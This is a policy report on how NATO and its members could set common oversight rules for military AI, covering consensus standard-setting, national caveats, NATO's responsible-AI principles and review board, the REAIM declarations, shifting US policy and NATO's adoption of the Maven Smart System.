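# Common oversight rules for AI used by allied militaries: NATO and its precedents

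## How an alliance makes common rules, and which rules AI needs

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America, founded in 1949. It has few forces of its own. When it runs an operation, member states lend soldiers, ships and aircraft to a NATO commander and keep the right to withdraw them. NATO runs its own headquarters, commands and agencies. SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium, is its top military headquarters for operations, and an agency, the NCIA, buys and runs its networks and software.

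These bodies and the members' armed forces now use artificial intelligence, often in decision-support systems. This software gathers data and proposes options, such as possible targets, and a person decides. At a summit in Ankara in 2026 the allies promised drones, a military cloud and AI models that would be interoperable, meaning able to work together. *NATO's digital arsenal*, by an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports the aim but warns that whoever defines the standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

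Overseeing AI systems is a separate task from connecting them. Oversight rules govern how states test, approve, use, log and suspend an AI system, and how they report its failures. NATO has principles for responsible AI and a review board to put them into practice, but binding rules would have to go through the alliance's ordinary process, which is slow and leaves its members a great deal of discretion.

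### Agreement without votes

NATO members make decisions by negotiating a text that all of them can accept, never by voting. This principle applies in every committee, from the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, downwards (NATO, 2023). The founding treaty does not require consensus. As the Swedish defence research agency points out, the treaty barely covers decision-making, and the consensus rule developed through practice (FOI, 2024).

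Under consensus, officials can circulate a proposal with a deadline, and it passes if no government objects in time. *To Protect the Pledge* explains that this silence procedure gives every ally a veto without requiring any of them to vote yes. A government that dislikes a measure can therefore let it through quietly.

Early in 2003 Turkey wanted NATO to plan its defence in case of war in neighbouring Iraq, and several allies objected. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, Belgium dropped its objection after becoming isolated, and radar aircraft and Patriot missiles then went to Turkey. Some American senators proposed abolishing NATO's consensus rule that year, without success. It seems that a lone objector can delay a decision more easily than block it, at least when an ally's safety is at stake. A holdout would face far less pressure in a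 dispute about how to test software.

### From draft to standard

Many of NATO's common rules are standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, of which NATO counts more than 1,200. The examples in NATO's *Standardization* (2022) include air-to-air refuelling, safety tests for ammunition and formats for sharing intelligence. An AI standard would have to go through the same procedure as these agreements, which NATO (2022) sets out in a directive for standards writers.

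Any interested party can propose a standard. A summit or other high-level body can also demand one, and the committees cannot reject that demand because the allies have already endorsed it. The Ankara pledge might serve as such a demand. A senior committee sets the task and gives it to a working group, which must first look for a suitable standard from outside NATO. If there is none, the group looks for a NATO standard it can modify, then for a civilian standards body willing to write one jointly. It drafts a standard from scratch only if these options fail.

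The finished draft goes to the members for ratification. A member can ratify with or without a timetable for implementing the standard, and in either case can attach reservations describing the parts it does not intend to carry out in full. All four forms of ratification count towards the committee's threshold for publishing the standard. In principle, a STANAG could therefore take effect even if every ratifying state had reservations and none had set a date for implementing it. A member can also decline to ratify or answer that it is not participating. A refusal amounts to an abstention unless the member also objects to publication, which stops the process and returns the draft to the committee. If the draft reaches the threshold and nobody objects, members receive a final request under a silence procedure of ten working days, and the standard then takes effect.

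Each state then has to change its own doctrine, training or purchasing, and it reports its progress through an online tool. The committees monitor those reports and can encourage members that lag. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* calls the whole system "basically voluntary" for states.

The directive requires NATO's own bodies to implement whatever standards are relevant to them, with no ratification needed. The members still have to agree on the text by consensus, but a rule on AI could then bind SHAPE without binding the army of a member that had not ratified it.

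The time it takes to update standards is another difficulty. Working groups review standards at least every five years. A small amendment needs only the committee's approval, but members must ratify the standard again if a change affects how people use it. Urgent cases can follow a fast track with short deadlines and a review within two years, but this still requires consensus.

### Soldiers remain under national orders

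A state that has ratified every relevant standard can still restrict what its troops do in a joint operation. Within NATO, such a restriction is called a national caveat. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald studied the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan up to 2009, drawing on about 85 interviews with officials and officers. Senior commanders had estimated that there were between 50 and 80 known restrictions. Some confined troops to one region, and others forbade them to fire first. Some were unwritten, and commanders could discover them only when a situation arose in which they applied.

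These limits can be dangerous. *NATO at War* (2014) recounts how, in the spring of 2006, a mob attacked a Norwegian team in the Afghan city of Meymana, and NATO's command could not send the nearest allied forces because their governments, especially Germany's, had barred them from leaving their own areas. British troops eventually came to help. National officers can also refuse an order on the spot, a power soldiers call the "red card". In June 1999 the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo against Russian reinforcements. His subordinate, the British general Mike Jackson, refused, and Clark appealed to London without success.

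An AI system that several allies share would run into the same limits. If a program recommends the closest unit for a rescue but has no record of that unit's caveats, it could recommend troops who cannot go. Programmers can enter written caveats as data, but not unwritten ones. Saideman and Auerswald also found that coalition governments tend to impose more caveats, because each party whose consent a deployment needs can demand conditions. Reservations to an AI standard would probably follow the same pattern.

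### Secrets and the machines that hold them

Classification adds a separate layer of permission. NATO sorts its classified information into four levels by the harm a leak would do: exceptionally grave damage for COSMIC TOP SECRET, grave damage for NATO SECRET, damage for NATO CONFIDENTIAL, and harm to the alliance's interests or effectiveness for NATO RESTRICTED. Release markings on a document name the states allowed to see it. People who handle NATO SECRET need a clearance from their own national authority, while those who handle NATO RESTRICTED need only a briefing, according to Knox Systems' *NATO Cybersecurity Frameworks*, a software vendor's guide. Computer systems need accreditation, a security authority's formal permission to run them on a network of a given classification. The authority reviews risk reports, security test plans and vulnerability assessments, and NATO lets the process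 vary with circumstances as long as it follows NATO security policy. A contract clause that NATO (2026) uses requires accreditation for every contractor's system that handles even NATO RESTRICTED information. These checks concern the protection of secrets, so a target-finding program could pass them and still be bad at finding targets.

### Three ways to share one system

Allies can come to depend on the same AI in quite different ways, and the power to enforce a rule shifts with each.

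A common rule has the best chance of working when NATO owns the system, or at least holds the contract for it. In 2025, for example, the NCIA bought the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir, for NATO's operational command. A NATO commander can order headquarters staff to stop using the software, the NCIA can write testing and reporting duties into the contract, and NATO standards apply without ratification. The rule has less force over national units that act on what the headquarters sends them.

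Each state can instead get its own copy. The United States is promoting a common software foundation for drones, the Government Reference Architecture. Any ally that adopts it would install it on its own aircraft, so a NATO rule would apply to those aircraft only if the ally ratified it and its own ministry applied it diligently. But the ally would not fully control its copy, because the US Air Force manages integration, updates and distribution. European manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see the source code of substantial parts, and American arms-export rules cover some elements. ECFR cites as a precedent the Storm Shadow cruise missile (SCALP in French service), which Britain and France gave to Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under those export rules and Washington had to approve. The United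 States did enforce a limit in that case, but it acted alone under its own law, and an alliance could not count on it to use the same power to enforce a common rule.

A company can also serve everyone from computers it owns or rents. Anthropic, an American company, offers Claude Mythos this way. Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Customers send requests and receive answers but never have a copy of the model. The company can cut off a customer or change the model for all of them overnight. An ally can forbid its own staff to use the service, but it can inspect the model only as far as the company agrees, and NATO has only the authority over the company that a contract gives it. Legal power over the company lies with the government of the country where it is based.

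The arrangements overlap when a program that NATO owns sends requests to a company's model. SHAPE, by issuing a suspension order, and the company, by its own decision, can then each switch off the same function.

### What the rules would have to cover

A decision-support system might scan drone video and mark vehicles as possible targets. A rule on testing it before use would have to specify which footage the testers use, how many mistakes they accept, and whether missing a tank counts the same as marking a school bus. A rule on permitted uses might allow the software to find vehicles but not to identify individual people. A rule on human decision would name the person who approves a target and, more usefully, what that person must look at first, since they could otherwise approve it without checking.

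After something goes wrong, investigators would need logs containing the video, the model version, its output and the officer's decision, all time-stamped. Rules on updates would specify which changes need new tests. Rules on suspension would specify who can switch the system off, for whom and on what evidence, and who can switch it on again. Rules on failure reports would define a failure and set a deadline for telling the other users.

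Most of these questions also arise for radios, and NATO has standardised military communications for decades. Radios are easier to standardise than AI because a standard can specify the signal. Link 16, NATO's data-sharing standard, carries fairly limited information, such as the positions of friendly forces and of targets that a radar or ship has already identified. Engineers can test whether a radio sends and receives the right messages, and one that passes will keep working correctly until someone alters it or it breaks.

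An AI model is much harder to test because its behaviour depends on the data, the version and, for language models, the prompt (the user's written instruction). Software that learned to spot vehicles in summer footage may do badly in snow. A supplier's update can improve one ability while damaging another. Two staff officers who phrase the same question differently can get different answers from a language model. A test result therefore holds for one version, used in one way, on one kind of data, and a five-year review cycle is too slow to keep up with the changes. A workable standard would have to leave out particular versions and specify which changes trigger a new test, who runs it and what happens to the system in the meantime.

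The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists poisoned training data and deceived sensors among the ways to interfere with military AI, and warns that users may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction. It argues that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error, rather than creating wholly new kinds of vulnerability. The study draws on interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios, so it offers informed judgement rather than measured failure rates. An ally that cannot tell a fault from an attack could reasonably start with reports from other allies that run the same software.

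### The case for common rules, and against them

The most obvious reason for common rules is that allies fight together. A multinational headquarters cannot work well if one state's officers may rely on a program's output and another state's officers must ignore it, especially if nobody learns of the difference until an operation has begun.

Allies also suffer from each other's mistakes. In September 2009 American aircraft bombed two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan at the request of a German commander. The strike killed more than a hundred civilians, according to *NATO at War*, and Germany faced criticism at home and abroad. No AI was involved, but responsibility would be split in the same way if one ally's software had picked the target and another ally's pilot had dropped the bomb. Few of the 32 members have the money and skill to test a frontier model thoroughly by themselves,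 and 32 separate examinations of one product would waste the time of scarce specialists.

The main objection to common rules is sovereignty. A government answers to its own parliament and courts for what its soldiers do, and it will not readily let a committee decide when they may use a weapon or must stop using it. ECFR also worries that a common standard built on American software could give Washington leverage over European operations. That concern is about who controls the standard, and ECFR itself wants a common architecture, with source code open to all participating governments and an independent multinational authority to certify and distribute it.

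Delay is a serious objection to detailed technical thresholds, which could be out of date before the last member ratified them. It matters much less for a duty to keep logs, or to warn other users within two days of a serious failure, because those duties do not depend on how the model works.

Critics can also object that consensus weakens every rule to what the most reluctant member will accept. Reservations reduce this problem a little, because a state can exempt itself from a strict clause without forcing the others to delete it. Commanders then have to know which ally has accepted which clause. This is a nuisance for tank ammunition, but it is more serious for an AI system that all the allies use at once, because one member's exemption from testing or reporting can put the others at risk.

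How well a common rule works therefore depends on who holds particular powers under it. Five questions bring this out, and they apply as well to older arrangements for networks, cipher equipment, aircraft and intelligence as they do to AI:

1. Who sets the rule? It may be all 32 members, a smaller group, one state or a company.
2. Who tests the system, and do the other users accept the result or repeat the work?
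3. Who sees the evidence, including test results, logs and source code?
4. Who can suspend use, and does the suspension cover one state's forces or everyone's?
5. Who must hear of a failure, and how soon?

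## NATO's principles for responsible AI and its review board

NATO's first direct attempt at common rules for AI was a list of six "Principles of Responsible Use", part of an AI strategy that the allies' defence ministers endorsed in October 2021. All 30 members at the time, including the United States, signed on to the strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Finland and Sweden joined the alliance later. A year after endorsing the strategy, the ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into checks that engineers and officers could apply.

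### The six principles

In the public summary of the strategy, NATO and its members "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider deploying will meet six conditions:

- Lawfulness: they develop and use it in accordance with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and a human being is clearly responsible.
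- Explainability and traceability: the application is "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or a member state has ways to verify it.
- Reliability: the application has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can interact with it appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in ways nobody intended.
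- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the application and its data.

Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles because it ties a test to a particular use. The other principles rely heavily on the word "appropriate". None of the six contains a number or deadline, names an official who must act, or requires an ally to tell other allies when a system fails.

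The commitment covers both NATO's own bodies and the member states, but it is a political promise. Members did not have to ratify it, as they do a NATO standard, so there are no recorded reservations or national progress reports. The allies described the principles as a "baseline" and said they do not supersede existing obligations. They also left the checking to "NATO and/or national" procedures, so a government can examine its own system and find that it complies without having to explain its finding to anyone. NATO itself took on one firmer duty, to carry out "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before deploying AI.

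NATO's principles are weak rules, but they were probably the only kind that 30 governments could have agreed on in 2021. Some of those governments already had national principles and did not want to rewrite them. The shared vocabulary is also of some use, since ministries can build their own procedures on it. The UK Ministry of Defence has senior officers for responsible AI, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers their work.

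### The 2024 revision

Ministers approved the first strategy before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Leaders endorsed a revised version at the Washington summit in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the revision makes generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) a top priority. NATO released only a summary of the revised version.

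The six principles did not change. In the summary, NATO distinguishes between narrow AI, which performs a specific task, and frontier models, which can perform many. The reliability principle is harder to apply to frontier models. A program that marks vehicles in video has a well-defined use, but a general language model can both summarise reports and rank targets. The sensible solution would be to approve each use separately rather than the model as a whole, but the summary does not state this explicitly.

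Most of the additions concern testing. The allies wanted more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the beginnings of an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluating AI. It would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, a NATO agency that supports start-ups working on defence technology. Three years after promising reliable AI, NATO also acknowledged that it needed to know more about which skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification services existed.

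### A board without powers of enforcement

Each member nominates one person to the review board. Nominees can come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and their fields range from computer science to law and philosophy. The board's published mandate is to build trust in military AI, translate NATO's principles into usable standards, and provide a forum where allies exchange practices.

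The review board's main products were to be toolkits and a certification standard. NATO bodies would have to comply with the standard "once issued", while member states could choose whether to adopt it. In the meantime, the people leading AI projects at NATO would periodically assess their own projects against the six principles.

Self-assessment has some value because a project team knows its software better than any outsider, and a good questionnaire can help the team notice problems such as an untested off switch. But the team also wants its project to go ahead, and the mandate does not establish an outside examiner to check that incentive.

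The board can share information from its work with the members, so other governments might learn something about how NATO's projects are doing. Its mandate does not give it the right to see source code or logs or the power to suspend a system, and does not require anyone to report failures to it. A NATO commander who learned that a targeting program was marking ambulances as military vehicles could stop using it, but the board could only advise the commander to stop.

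The allies also instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is a fair concern, because slow approval of a system that spots incoming missiles can also lead to deaths. But the board depends on persuasion, and it will find it hard to argue for delay with this instruction in its mandate.

### The missing certification standard

The board met on 7 February 2023 to begin work on the certification standard. According to NATO (2023), the standard was meant to help industry and institutions across the alliance check that new AI and data projects complied with international law and NATO's values. The board would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly on governability, traceability and reliability. NATO expected it to finish by the end of that year.

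The mandate describes a process standard, which governs how a team builds and manages a system. An assessor would check whether the team had defined the system's uses, kept records, run tests and assigned responsibility. This approach suits software that changes often, since the same procedure can apply to each new version, but a team can follow every step and still produce a program that recognises tanks poorly. NATO's approval of cipher equipment, by contrast, applies to particular products.

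NATO's public documents do not show that the board ever finished the standard. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, Nguyen (2024), an adviser on data and AI at NATO headquarters, listed the alliance's main policy milestones on new technology in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. Her list includes the creation of the review board but no certification standard, and the challenges she named include technology outpacing the development of rules and standards. In its revised strategy two months later, NATO treated a baseline recommendation on certifying AI as work still to be done.

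The clearest evidence comes from NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an official overview with a timeline that runs to July 2026. The overview records the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion. The timeline includes the opening of a regional office in London and a pilot catalogue of products, so it would probably include a finished standard too. The overview still describes the review board as the focal point of NATO's efforts to govern AI, so the board seems to have continued past its deadline.

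NATO may have completed the standard and kept it internal. When David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, presented the 2021 strategy, he said, "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A restricted document could still guide NATO's own staff, but it would be of little help to the companies the board was also writing for unless NATO gave it to them with their contracts. If NATO never issued the standard, its own bodies' duty to comply has never taken effect.

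NATO has not publicly explained the delay. The board started work about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, an awkward time to write an AI standard. NATO also began to give speed more priority. In June 2025 its leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to get new technology into allied forces within 24 months and encourages governments to accept more risk. The plan still envisages "NATO standards of approval" for new products, so NATO may yet introduce certification under another name.

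### What testers can use in 2026

NATO has made more visible progress with test sites. By March 2024 DIANA's network had 182 test centres in 28 allied countries, twice as many as before. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed to set up a network of NATO Innovation Ranges, where companies and armed forces can try out equipment. The Latvian range, which specialises in uncrewed systems, began its first testing and evaluation campaign in March 2026. NATO is also planning a marketplace for counter-drone systems it has tested.

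These test centres meet a practical need, but NATO has not published a common pass mark for responsible AI that they could apply. One centre might fail a program that misses a tenth of the vehicles in a video, while another passes a program with the same error rate because its operators can check the footage. Allies could not then use the centres' reports to compare the programs. Adding more centres makes this problem worse until they share a method.

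In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization also released a study of meaningful human control over military AI, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Such a study can inform a standard but is not binding.

The most developed national tool that allies could borrow is an online toolkit from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO. It helps project teams assess risks throughout the life of an AI product. Under President Biden, officials had published or were preparing versions for foreign allies, according to Breaking Defense. In August 2026 the toolkit was still based on the department's ethical principles for AI. However, the description of what teams use it to address had been shortened since February from "potential risks and ethical considerations" to "potential risks". Like NATO's own assessments,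 the toolkit relies on teams to examine themselves.

### Turning "governability" into a test

Governability is a good principle to try to make testable, because few would dispute that people should be able to turn off a misbehaving system. Suppose a NATO headquarters runs a decision-support system that marks vehicles in drone video, and several allies receive the results. An evaluator cannot pass or fail the system on whether it "allows for" deactivation. She needs more specific requirements, like those below. The figures are illustrative, since NATO has published none.

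| Requirement | What the evaluator does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A designated officer on every shift can stop the software without asking the supplier | Arrives unannounced and tells that officer to stop it | The officer lacks the access rights or does not know how |
| No new suggestion appears on any screen more than 60 seconds after the order | Repeats the stop 59 times, including at busy hours and over poor connections | One suggestion arrives late |
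| Every unit that received a suggestion in the past hour gets a warning within five minutes | Checks the screens of all receiving units | One unit gets no warning |
| The software raises an alarm when its errors increase | Feeds in snowy footage in which experts have already labelled the vehicles | It makes 20 wrong markings before the alarm |
| Staff can continue without it | Has them assess a set of targets by hand | They cannot finish in the time that the commander allows |
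| Only an authorised officer can restart it, after recording a reason | Tries to restart it from an ordinary account | It restarts |

The number 59 comes from a standard calculation. If the stop function failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or a little under 5 per cent. An evaluator who sees 59 clean trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. At the same confidence level, 20 clean trials would show only that the rate is below about 14 per cent, and it would take 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 59 tests on one quiet afternoon would be much weaker evidence.

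The need to warn other units is easy to overlook. Switching off the software does not remove a false target it has already sent to an artillery unit, so a system could pass a simple off-switch test and still contribute to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

Allies could disagree about almost every row, including how far the officer's power extends. If a Dutch officer sees a serious fault, she may be entitled to disconnect Dutch forces, but other governments might not want her to disconnect theirs. A switch that disconnects everyone is safer when the fault is real, but it also lets an enemy who steals one officer's password blind the whole headquarters. The obvious compromise is to let each state disconnect itself and let only the NATO commander stop the system for all. In either case, whoever acts would have to tell the other users at once.

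The supplier's role is just as contentious. A small ally with few engineers might want the company to be able to shut down a faulty model remotely. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current US policy on AI in national security, requires agencies to guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. That makes sense for an army that does not want a company to switch off its software during a battle. If allies shared the system, they would have to settle whether US approval was enough or whether the company needed theirs too.

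The time limit depends on what the human does. A delay of 60 seconds is probably tolerable if the software only suggests targets and a person has to act on them, but it could be far too long if the software starts the action and a person merely watches. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages future systems of the second type, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even so, allies with different plans for human control would want different limits, and each could claim that its own limit satisfies "governability".

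### Fewer signatures in A Coruña

Governments would agree on such details only if they still wanted common rules, and the evidence that they do is mixed. When the review board began its work, the United States was promoting similar rules. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed. The declaration was voluntary and overlapped heavily with NATO's principles. Governments promised legal reviews, well-defined uses, auditable methods, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate systems that behaved in unintended ways. They also promised that senior officials would oversee the uses with the gravest consequences.

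The State Department held the launch in The Hague during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits produce non-binding texts that states can endorse. Reuters reports that around 60 states endorsed each text, at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, gives more than 50 for The Hague and more than 60 for Seoul. RSIS counts China among the supporters in 2023, but Reuters does not. Both report that the United States endorsed the two texts.

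The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed its joint declaration at the close, and the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

Comparisons with earlier summits need some care because governments can sign late. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by the end of February. A later list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, including 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Turkey. The eight missing members are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Allies that border Russia are split, with Finland and Norway on the list and Poland and the Baltic states absent, so exposure to Russia alone does not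 seem to explain reluctance to accept limits.

The REAIM text that the 24 allies accepted comes closer to oversight rules than anything in NATO's principles. It invites states to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, train people before they use a system in operations, and test each system for defined uses. It says that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. It also encourages governments to name a national contact for responsible AI, whom allies could call after a failure. All of this is voluntary. Sharing covers national policies and methods "where consistent with national security", and no state has to tell an ally about a particular incident.

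The supporters mainly argued that AI is advancing faster than the rules for its use, which raises the risk of accidents, miscalculation and unintended escalation. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead. He concluded that Russian and Chinese progress made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, according to Mediafax, a Romanian outlet that carried the Reuters story.

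Some governments hesitated for reasons that had little to do with AI. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, and RSIS mentions the recent alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some states were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Resistance grew as the text became more specific, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn principles into tests.

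### The American position

A few months earlier, in October 2025, the United States had told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it rejected centralised global governance of AI, that rules must respect national sovereignty, and that unnecessary restrictions would hold back innovation (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). In November, the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on military AI in the committee (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly later adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5.

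The United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over "America's warfighters". It also claimed that the United States remained the "gold standard" for military use of AI, noting that it had been the first country to adopt ethical principles for it, and welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN. That offer is hard to reconcile with what happened in A Coruña, because the REAIM summits are held outside the UN and their texts are not binding.

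The Europeans do not always vote for limits either. According to the United Nations record, Britain and France voted with the United States, NATO's only other nuclear power, against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

Policy inside the Pentagon has shifted as well. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the armed forces a new AI strategy. In it the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the defence department, declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. Several of its orders bear directly on common rules:

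- The department's AI office must arrange for forces to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The strategy names testing and certification among the areas where it wants to remove obstacles.
- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and the department must use models without company policies that limit lawful military applications.
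- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

According to Defense One (2026), the strategy treats "responsible AI" itself as one of the obstacles. For allies, the orders on speed and testing probably matter more. The final silence procedure alone takes ten working days for a NATO standard. A common NATO test of each new model would have to finish within the month, or American forces would already be using a version that their allies had not examined. Because a NATO standard is not an American statute, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive a test that the United States had accepted through NATO.

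The other two orders are easier to reconcile with the six principles. "Any lawful use" appears compatible with the lawfulness principle, although allies' laws differ. The order on "tuning" need not conflict with NATO's promise to reduce bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. A dispute would be more likely over a language model that helps assess people than over a program that recognises tanks.

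The presidential memorandum of June 2026 continued the turn towards speed. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced as a move from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". The new memorandum also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. But it kept much of the older substance. According to Carahsoft's summary, agencies must ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable, test it rigorously throughout, and hold commanders responsible at every level. These requirements are compatible with NATO's principles on reliability, governability and accountability.

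The 2021 agreement still holds on paper. NATO continues to list the six principles, and the United States still cites its own. But the willingness to let anyone else define what the principles require has weakened, and a common test depends on that willingness. The United States could probably accept "governability" for many years as long as nobody attached a specific limit to it, such as 60 seconds.

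The certification standard may be easier to save than a rule for national forces. The American objections at the UN concerned sovereignty and control over American troops, and they have little force against a standard that binds only NATO's own bodies. Because NATO decides by consensus, the United States could still block the standard, and it might object if the tests delayed purchases of American software. But NATO's headquarters staff already use such software, and the alliance can require them to test the off switch without any government's ratification.

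## Maven Smart System at NATO's military headquarters

The Maven Smart System, which NATO bought from Palantir in 2025, is the main AI software that the alliance itself owns. It has more than 10,000 users and serves Allied Command Operations, the command that plans and runs NATO's operations from SHAPE. NATO holds the contract and runs the software on its own servers, so if it can apply its AI principles to any system, it can apply them to this one. It has said very little about the rules for using Maven, though it has said a good deal about how quickly it bought the system.

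### From sensor data to a decision

The software grew out of Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon began in 2017. Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to The Decoder's *Project Maven reaches Europe*. Palantir's version has since become central to American operations. *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), published by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, cites reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

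Maven starts by collecting data. NATO's version takes in satellite images and situation reports. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs SHAPE's Maven team, told the AFCEA conference that the system had brought together 15 existing systems in less than a year. Poland, which has bought its own copy, will also feed it data from drones, radar and reconnaissance systems, according to Notizie.it's *Polonia, accordo con Palantir da 300 milioni per l’AI militare* (2026).

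The software then arranges everything in a common structure called an ontology. A vehicle that appears in both a satellite image and a patrol's report should show up once, with both pieces of evidence attached. AI models search the material for objects and patterns. Maven can detect Russian troop movements, find gaps in the allies' defences and recommend moving units to fill them, according to Forsal's *Maven Smart System przyspieszy reakcję NATO*, a Polish account of reporting by *The Times*.

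According to ERR's *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks*, a NATO official told Politico that Palantir's Maven system can help identify targets in satellite images, suggest a suitable weapon, calculate the ammunition needed and automatically order replacements. A person is supposed to decide whether to strike. Maven can then pass that decision on because it links NATO's command systems. David wants to build what he calls "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", a continuous data link from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it.

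Mistakes can arise between these steps as well as within them. Suppose a satellite and a drone photograph the same rocket launcher ten minutes apart, and the launcher moves three kilometres in between. If the software fails to match the two sightings, the commander sees two launchers and gets a recommendation for two strikes. The models recognised the launcher correctly both times, so a test of recognition alone would miss the error.

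### Fifteen months from contract to readiness

NCIA and Palantir finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls this one of the quickest purchases in the alliance's history and lists targeting and planning among the system's purposes. In the British defence think tank RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst called the speed "insane by defence standards". He said armed forces usually take years to buy, certify and deploy software, and by then it is typically out of date.

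SHAPE expected to start using Maven within 30 days of announcing the purchase in April, and first used it in an exercise in May. In August, more than 100 people trained on it at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises. David said then that the next big exercise, Steadfast Duel, would be the command's "first real test" of the technology, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). The software also reached the NATO command at Brunssum in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, a defence publisher, that users were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and urged care over the data going into and out of it.

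Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and SHAPE announced this on 30 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Reports therefore give two dates for when the system became fully ready. NCIA confirmed the finding in a letter to SHAPE on 26 June.

NCIA's announcement does not include the contract's price, and Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the value was undisclosed. Euronews later wrote that Palantir had won a €480 million NATO tender, while The Next Web wrote that neither side had disclosed the value, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The US Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven in 2024, so Euronews may have mistakenly reported the Army's figure as NATO's, and in euros instead of dollars. The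 €480 million figure is doubtful unless NATO or Palantir confirms it.

### What "full technical" readiness covers

In its letter, NCIA told SHAPE that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. The agency that bought the system was reporting to the command that uses it. Neither has published the requirements, which might include a maximum error rate for target detection or might only specify that the software connects to certain databases and stays online.

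NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. In NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), David said this gave his team "full authorization" to use Maven for everything, including missions. But the board's decision, like any accreditation, covers only the protection of secrets.

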